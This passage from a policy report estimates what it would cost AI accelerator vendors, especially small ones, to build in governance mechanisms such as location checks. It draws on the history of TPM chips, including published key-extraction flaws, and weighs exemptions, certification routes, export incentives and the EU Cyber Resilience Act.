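Suppliers now aim for stronger certificates. The targets STMicroelectronics lists for its $2.64 chip are a Common Criteria evaluation against highly capable attackers and FIPS 140-3 certification with Level 3 physical security. The chip has a protective shield, sensors for abnormal conditions, and defences against side-channel and fault attacks. Serious physical protection can evidently be cheap on a small chip that sells in large numbers. One evaluation also serves every PC maker that buys the chip.

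### Flaws that certification missed

In October 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw in how Infineon's security chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used form of public-key cryptography. The keys followed a pattern that let an attacker work out some private keys from the public ones without physical access to the chip. The faulty code had been in use for about five years, including in products with FIPS and Common Criteria certificates.

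New firmware corrected the key generator but could not strengthen existing keys. PC makers had to distribute the update for their own models, and owners had to install it and replace the affected keys. The flaw also affected Estonia's national identity cards, which used Infineon chips. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards until their holders updated them.

Two years later, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) reported in *TPM-FAIL* that two other TPMs took slightly different amounts of time to sign a message depending on secret values. By timing many signatures, they recovered private keys from Intel's firmware TPM in under two minutes and from a separate STMicroelectronics chip after fewer than 40,000 measurements. They also recovered a key from Intel's TPM over a local network. The affected devices included products validated at FIPS 140-2 Level 2 and Common Criteria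 EAL4+, a fairly high assurance level. The Common Criteria evaluation missed the flaw even though its requirements for TPMs explicitly covered timing attacks.

| | Intel | STMicroelectronics |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers reported the flaw | 1 February 2019 | 15 May 2019 |
| Repair | Firmware update, 12 November 2019 | Researchers confirmed a corrected product, 12 September 2019 |
| Time taken | 9 months | 4 months |

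Intel traced its problem to an outdated copy of its own cryptographic library. An accelerator startup that copies an open root of trust and then stops following the project's updates could make the same mistake.

Moghimi and colleagues pointed to one Common Criteria certificate for the STMicroelectronics chip, but *sec-certs* (2023) describes a search through related certificates that found six matching the vulnerable firmware versions. A regulator would need to know immediately which accelerators shared a faulty block, so when it certifies an accelerator, it should ask which blocks the chip contains.

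These flaws would be more serious in a governance mechanism. The researchers modified the computer's operating system to time the TPM precisely, and the owner of an accelerator could do the same to extract the chip's identity key. Repair would also be harder than on a PC, where an honest owner wants a new key. If an accelerator's permanent key leaked, the regulator could not tell remotely whether a request for a replacement came from the real chip or from someone with the stolen key. It might have to inspect the chip or stop accepting its identity.

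### Shortages and excluded machines

After Microsoft announced Windows 11 in June 2021, people who feared their PCs would not qualify bought plug-in TPM boards, and resellers listed boards for around $100 that had previously cost about $25. Many buyers did not need one because their processor already had a firmware TPM that was switched off, so clearer instructions would have prevented much of the rush.

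TPMs can still be slow to arrive. In September 2026, Mouser listed a 26-week factory lead time for some Infineon TPMs, with deliveries scheduled for 2027. This matters little to a vendor that orders early, but if a vendor needs them at short notice to meet a new rule, a six-month wait for a $2 part could cost as much as the six-month launch delay in the earlier example, up to $3,750 per planned accelerator.

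The larger cost came when Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Owners of PCs that could not run Windows 11 had to replace them, switch to another operating system, go without security updates or enrol in extended updates. Microsoft initially charged home users $30 for an extra year, with some free options. Businesses paid $61 per PC for the first year, and the price doubled in each of the next two, for a total of $427.

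The research firm Canalys estimated in 2023 that about 240 million PCs could become electronic waste because they did not qualify for Windows 11. If every owner paid $30 for a year of extended Windows 10 security updates, the total would be $7.2 billion. Putting a $2 TPM into the same number of new machines would cost $480 million.

The TPM could account for only part of the $7.2 billion, because Windows 11 also has processor requirements. Microsoft said in June 2021 that it was raising the security baseline by requiring more modern processors. Dell warns that its PCs with sixth- and seventh-generation Intel processors do not qualify, even with their TPM upgraded to version 2.0. Neither source gives the number of PCs that failed only the TPM requirement.

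The comparison still shows that an estimate for new accelerators would omit a cost to owners of older chips, who could lose years of use if a regulator or major customer stopped accepting chips without a particular form of attestation. If a year's use of a $30,000 accelerator is worth $6,000, retiring 1,000 of them two years early would cost $12 million. The Defense Department avoided this kind of loss by applying its TPM rule only to new purchases.

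### China's separate standard

China restricted foreign TPMs and developed its own. By 2006, Lenovo was selling PCs with a Chinese security chip called Hengzhi, which did not follow the Trusted Computing Group's specifications. In 2007, the Chinese cryptography regulator published a specification for a Trusted Cryptography Module, which has similar functions but uses Chinese encryption algorithms. PC makers therefore had to prepare different configurations for different countries, and the Chinese modules later caused problems with Windows 11.

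TPM 2.0 partly closed the gap by letting manufacturers choose among algorithms, including Chinese ones, so governments could use a common interface without all having to trust the same algorithm or supplier. Microsoft suggests the new version may reduce the need for exceptions in "certain countries and regions".

PC makers could cope with the division because the TPM was a separate chip, which they could replace or leave out without redesigning the processor. An accelerator vendor facing two incompatible standards would have to put both mechanisms on the die or make two versions. The second mechanism would add little silicon, but it could need its own $6.4 million of design and certification.

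The Chinese case also weakens the claim that a single worldwide rule made the TPM universal. Even a modest chip that served its owner raised concerns about foreign control.

### Where the comparison holds

| | TPM in a PC | Governance mechanism in an accelerator | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A standard part, or firmware from the processor maker | A block fitted to each design | TPM prices leave out most integration work |
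| Supply | Several competing suppliers | The vendor, or a supplier of circuit blocks | Competition may do less to reduce costs |
| Volume | Hundreds of millions of PCs | From about 1,000 chips to millions | Fixed costs weigh far more on small vendors |
| Certification | One evaluation can serve many PC makers | Each chip needs at least some testing | Sharing is possible but incomplete |
| Owner | Usually wants the protection | May want to defeat it | More hardening, testing and inspection |
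| Role | Answers commands | May measure or stop computation | The TPM has no equivalent cost |

There is a difference over ownership, but it is less absolute than the table suggests. Raj and colleagues recall that critics first saw TPMs as a way to make people give corporations control of their machines, particularly to enforce copyright. Employers use TPM attestations to decide which computers may join their networks, but a person who refuses attestation loses access only to that network and still has a working PC. A location or identity rule could work similarly, with a cloud provider or regulator refusing to recognise a chip that fails the check.

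The PC market also differs from the accelerator market. As late as 2023, NSA's *Procurement Acceptance Testing Guide* described a server's TPM as typically an add-on that officials had to specify when ordering. The near-universal use of TPMs in laptops is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a similar function would spread through data centres.

The firmware TPM is a fair guide to the on-chip cost of Level 1 when the vendor already has a protected key and a secure place to run the code. It doesn't indicate the cost of landmark servers, a registry or investigations, because nobody uses TPMs to monitor where PCs are.

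Level 2 is the closest match to the TPM. The TPM's $2 price supports a low estimate for the silicon, and for the whole mechanism when a vendor sells millions of units. A startup could approach that price only by using the same finished block as many other customers. Soldering a $2 TPM beside the accelerator would be cheaper, but the TPM would prove its own identity rather than the accelerator's.

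The TPM stops being a useful comparison at Level 3. It can protect a licence record, but it does not count an accelerator's work or halt its computing circuits, and those functions account for most of the added engineering. The price of a TPM also does not include the enclosure or the interlock of Level 4.

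## Writing the rule so that small vendors can bear it

Legislators can decide which chips need a mechanism, when the duty starts, what counts as proof and who pays for the parts that every vendor needs, though they cannot give an accelerator startup the sales volume of a TPM maker. Timing usually matters most. For a vendor selling 20,000 chips, location reporting with a new root of trust and shared landmark servers came to about $527 a chip, whereas a six-month delay could cost up to $3,750 a chip. If a government subsidised the engineering but set an impossible deadline, the vendor could still face the larger cost of delay.

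### Which chips, and from when

A performance threshold removes the entire cost for chips below it, including student projects and most open RISC-V designs. It also leaves systems built from several chips just under the threshold uncontrolled. With a limit of 4,800 on the American export scale, four chips scoring 4,700 each would together outscore an H100, which scores about 15,800. Vendors design chips to fit such limits. After the first export rules in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with links between chips just slow enough to escape the controls. The 2023 rules dropped the test of link speed and added one for performance per unit of die area, which covers small but fast chips.

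A threshold doesn't help a startup with a fast chip and few customers. Exempting a company's first 5,000 chips would help it when the fixed cost per chip is highest. But if 20 startups each sold 5,000 exempt chips, 100,000 accelerators would lack the mechanism, about six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Limiting how many exempt chips one customer may buy would only partly solve this. Burga notes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that smugglers can set up a shell company online within hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. Exempt vendors should therefore still have to record their buyers.

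It would also be better for the duty to begin with the first chip that the company tapes out after passing the exemption limit. If the full $10.5 million behind that $527 fell due at chip 5,001, a vendor earning a gross profit of $15,000 a chip would need to sell about 700 more chips to recover it. The design already on sale might also have no root of trust.

Tying the date to tape-out would help larger vendors too. A vendor six months from tape-out when the law passes could finish its current chip and put the mechanism into the next one. But new chips would continue to come out without the mechanism for a year or more, and some vendors would rush to tape out before the date.

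The rule can also set different dates for different mechanisms. Burga's draft rule would recognise location checks 60 days after publication and performance limits, such as revocable operating licences, after ten months. Ten months is much shorter than the CNAS range of 18 months to four years for hardened features. The short timeline does little harm in Burga's scheme, where certification is voluntary and a late vendor only misses a reward, but under a mandate a late vendor would be unable to sell its chips.

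### What counts as proof

Letting vendors choose how to comply can save a small vendor a lot of money. A startup with chips at 20 sites would pay $200,000 a year for inspections, compared with $900,000 for a private landmark network. Huizenga's June 2026 text also accepts declarations by trusted companies, so a startup that sold only to Microsoft could rely on Microsoft's declaration. American companies and their subsidiaries could easily make such declarations, but the Secretary of Commerce would first have to find any other company reliable.

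The text also lets requirements vary "by geographical region and by party", based on national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion, so a vendor's size is not an obvious reason for lighter requirements. The drawback of letting vendors choose among options is that most will choose the cheapest, and CSET found that only physical inspections and pings met all its criteria.

Self-declaration would replace the certificate required before sale with a signed statement and later audits. It would mainly save time. A FIPS certificate costs the 20,000-chip vendor about $45 a chip, while each month of waiting can cost up to $625 a chip. But the regulator would lose the chance to find faults while the vendor can still correct the circuits.

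Audits deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If a vendor saves *S* by skipping the work, the regulator audits a share *a* of declarations, and an audit finds a false one with probability *q*, the penalty *P* must satisfy

$$P > \frac{S}{a\,q}$$

If the regulator audited one declaration in ten and caught half of the false ones it audited, the penalty would have to be $18 million to deter a vendor from skipping $900,000 of certification work. A startup about to run out of money might still take the risk, since it could not pay the fine anyway. A provisional certificate, like the CMVP's interim validations, is a reasonable compromise for the key store, where a hardware flaw would be permanent.

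### A reusable block for the vendor with 20,000 chips

A supplier could sell accelerator companies a finished, validated root of trust, perhaps based on Caliptra. The table compares buying that block with licensing only the circuits and doing the rest in-house. Under the table's assumptions, buying the block shrinks the integration team from ten engineers for 18 months to five for a year. The cost of certification falls to NIST's $2,500 fee for moving a validated block to another chip, plus an assumed $50,000 for the laboratory and half a year of one engineer's time.

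| Cost | Circuits only | Pre-certified block |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Integration | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Certification | $0.9 million | $0.2 million |
| Location firmware | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| One-twentieth share of 500 landmark servers, five years | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Total | $10.5 million | $6.8 million |
| Per chip | $526 | $341 |

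The block saves the vendor $185 a chip, or about a third. The vendor still has to connect it properly, load keys at the factory, write the location firmware and patch it for years. It also pays 64 cents a chip for silicon and may lose customers who dislike the mechanism.

No supplier has published a price for such a block, so the $1 million fee needs checking. If a supplier spent $6.4 million on design and certification, the same amount a vendor would spend alone, it could recover that from seven customers at that price. With two customers, it would need $3.2 million from each, which would eliminate more than half of the saving. A vendor using a different factory process would need another layout and new tests of the noise source.

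Landmark servers are now the largest item, at 46 per cent of the total. If the rule only required proof that a chip was outside China, 20 vendors could share IAPS's 36 servers for $225,000 each over five years, and the cost would fall to $196 a chip. Requiring less precision would therefore save nearly as much as arranging a certified block.

A government could also pay for the block and give it away. The $6.4 million is about half of what CBO expects the Commerce Department to spend on the committee version of the Chip Security Act. Dropping the fee would save this vendor another $50 a chip. Caliptra already supplies free circuits, so public money would be better spent on finished layouts, laboratory tests, location firmware and a permanent team to maintain them. The main risk is that one mistake could affect every vendor at once, as the Infineon key flaw did. Some foreign buyers would also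 distrust a block that the American government had paid for, even if they could inspect its circuits.

Shared services would save more at Level 3. Round-the-clock staff for a licence server cost $7.5 million over five years, which is $375 a chip for this vendor alone but $19 if 20 vendors split the bill. A long outage of a shared server would stop work for the customers of all 20 vendors, so the saving would be hard to justify without a second, independent service on standby.

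### Rewards in place of a duty

Burga would make chips with the mechanism easier to export. The proposal builds on an exception in the January 2025 export rules that let a company in certain countries import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. For destinations with a higher risk of smuggling, Burga would cut the limit to 200 but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. At a gross profit of $15,000 a chip, the extra 1,500 sales could earn a vendor up to $22.5 million a year from a single large customer, more than twice the $10.5 million bill.

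Vendors with no such customers would gain nothing from a reward, but they would have no obligation to add the mechanisms. This makes a reward attractive to small firms, but it also means that a reward cannot achieve universal coverage. Burga considers a blanket requirement reasonable for location checks, but fears that extending it to other mechanisms would force vendors to adopt them before they were commercially viable.

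One precedent is a 2016 American rule that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard. Burga reports that all the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet that standard. But encryption was already a mature product in 2016, and there is no comparable supply of products for on-chip licensing.

Each chip model would need certification, with a faster route for mechanisms that officials had already approved. Applicants would have to prove that their mechanism worked and pay for the testing. This favours large vendors, unless small ones can buy an approved design block. The scheme would also need a new legal basis, since Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes the January 2025 rules as rescinded.

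Regulators should decide in advance what evidence would make them change course.

| Choice | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Performance threshold | New chips cluster just below the limit, and customers buy them in large sets |
| Volume exemption | Vendors split into several companies, or exempt chips turn up in big clusters |
| Staged dates | Tape-outs surge before the deadline, or most vendors request extensions |
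| Choice of methods | Smuggled chips came from sites that had passed the cheapest check |
| Self-declaration with audits | Audits find many more faults than vendors report |
| Pre-certified block | One supplier remains, and its fee rises |
| Public reference design | Few vendors use it, or its security fixes do not reach chips in use |
| Shared services | One outage or break-in affects many vendors |
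| Easier exports | Only the largest exporters apply |

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU already has a broad security mandate for hardware, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which entered into force in December 2024. It covers most products with digital elements sold in the EU, from toys to processors, wherever the manufacturer is based. It protects users and does not require location reporting or limits on use. Manufacturers must design products securely and fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains that compliant products will bear the CE mark and that national authorities will enforce the rules.

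The law sorts products by how much damage a security failure could do.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most products | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, routers, processors with security-related functions | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | An outside body |
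| Critical | Smartcards, secure elements, hardware security boxes | An outside body, or a European certification scheme if the Commission requires one |

A product's core function determines its class, and containing an important component does not by itself move the product to a higher one. An accelerator with a tamper-resistant root of trust could therefore stay in a class that allows self-assessment, even though the same root of trust would need outside assessment if sold as a separate chip. This is sensible for ordinary security, but a governance mandate that copied these classes could leave the governance mechanism untested, so the mandate would have to require assessment of the mechanism itself.

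Small firms must meet the same security requirements as large ones, but they get help with procedure. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets may use simplified technical documents, and authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline for reporting a vulnerability. Assessment bodies must consider the needs of firms with up to 249 staff when setting fees. This relief ends well below 500 employees, the size at which Trebbi and Zhang found the compliance burden heaviest in the United States. Cerebras has 708 employees and would not qualify for any of it.

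The CRA also has a category for open-source stewards, organisations that support free software for commercial use without selling it as a product. They must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some vulnerabilities, but they are exempt from fines. The category covers software, and it is unclear whether that includes circuit code such as Caliptra's. A chip mandate should state in its definitions whether circuit code is covered.

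In its 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost up to about €29 billion, or 2 per cent of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. It expected the law to reduce the cost of security incidents by €180–290 billion a year. At $30,000 a chip, the 20,000-chip vendor's $10.5 million bill is a similar share of its revenue, 1.8 per cent. For a vendor with 1,000 chips, the same bill is 35 per cent of revenue, which a market-wide average would not show.

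Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance to support implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the guidance focuses particularly on small firms.

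The technical standards are running late. European standards bodies agreed to write about 41 of them, according to *Where the CRA stands today*, a page on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. In July the Commission proposed moving the 2026 drafting deadlines back by two months without changing the dates in the law, according to the same site's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*.

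Two months matter to a chip company because it must finalize a design long before the first sale. If a chip needs nine months from tape-out to first sale, one that goes on sale in December 2027 must tape out by March 2027. The deadline in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) also applies to each unit sold, so a 2025 design still in production in 2028 has to comply. The EU allowed three years between the CRA's entry into force and its full application, yet chip designers may have only a few months with the finished standards. A one-year American deadline would leave much less room for delays in the standards.

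### The Huizenga amendment and the missing cost study

Huizenga's amendment would require the Commerce Department to study costs before writing the rule. The Secretary would identify possible mechanisms, analyse their costs, develop incentives for industry to adopt them, and recommend a set that was technically feasible and cost-effective. The department would have to consult companies in the supply chain, security experts and academics. Its report to Congress, due within 210 days, could also recommend more flexible export controls for chips with the mechanisms, which is close to Burga's idea. The amendment provides no money for other incentives.

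The House does not appear to have voted on the amendment. Under the House Rules Committee's July rule, members could offer only the amendments printed in its report. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Floor Amendment Tracker* lists a Huizenga amendment on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain, but not the one on chips. The House then passed the defence bill 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk. The chip provisions could still become law through the December deal between House and Senate leaders, with or without the cost study.

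The amendment does not say which costs the first study must count. It is more specific about a later assessment, due within two years, which would cover effects on chip performance, new vulnerabilities, resistance to tampering and the cost of defeating a mechanism on a large scale. Those are good measures, but they leave out most of what determines whether a small vendor can comply. A useful study would measure:

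- die area and speed, from trial layouts of a large GPU, a small accelerator and a design that is not a GPU;
- engineering time and licence fees, separately for a vendor's first compliant chip and its later ones;
- laboratory time and government waiting time, recorded separately;
- months of delay to first sale, and the share of customers who went elsewhere;
- five years of running costs, including servers, patches, false alarms and investigations;
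- losses to owners from downtime or from older chips that no longer qualify;
- the work that vendors would have done without a mandate;
- the cost of cheating on one chip and on 10,000, since an attack that works on every chip costs little per chip.

The results should show costs separately for different sales volumes, such as 1,000, 20,000 and a million chips, because a single average would mostly reflect Nvidia's costs. Startups may refuse to share their budgets with a department that also licenses their exports, so an independent body such as a federally funded research centre could collect the figures and publish only ranges.

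The first report would have to rely on simulated layouts, existing products and vendors' records, because 210 days is hardly enough time to design, manufacture and measure a new test chip. The department could commission test chips at the same time and have measurements ready for the two-year assessment, before it decides whether to require anything stronger.
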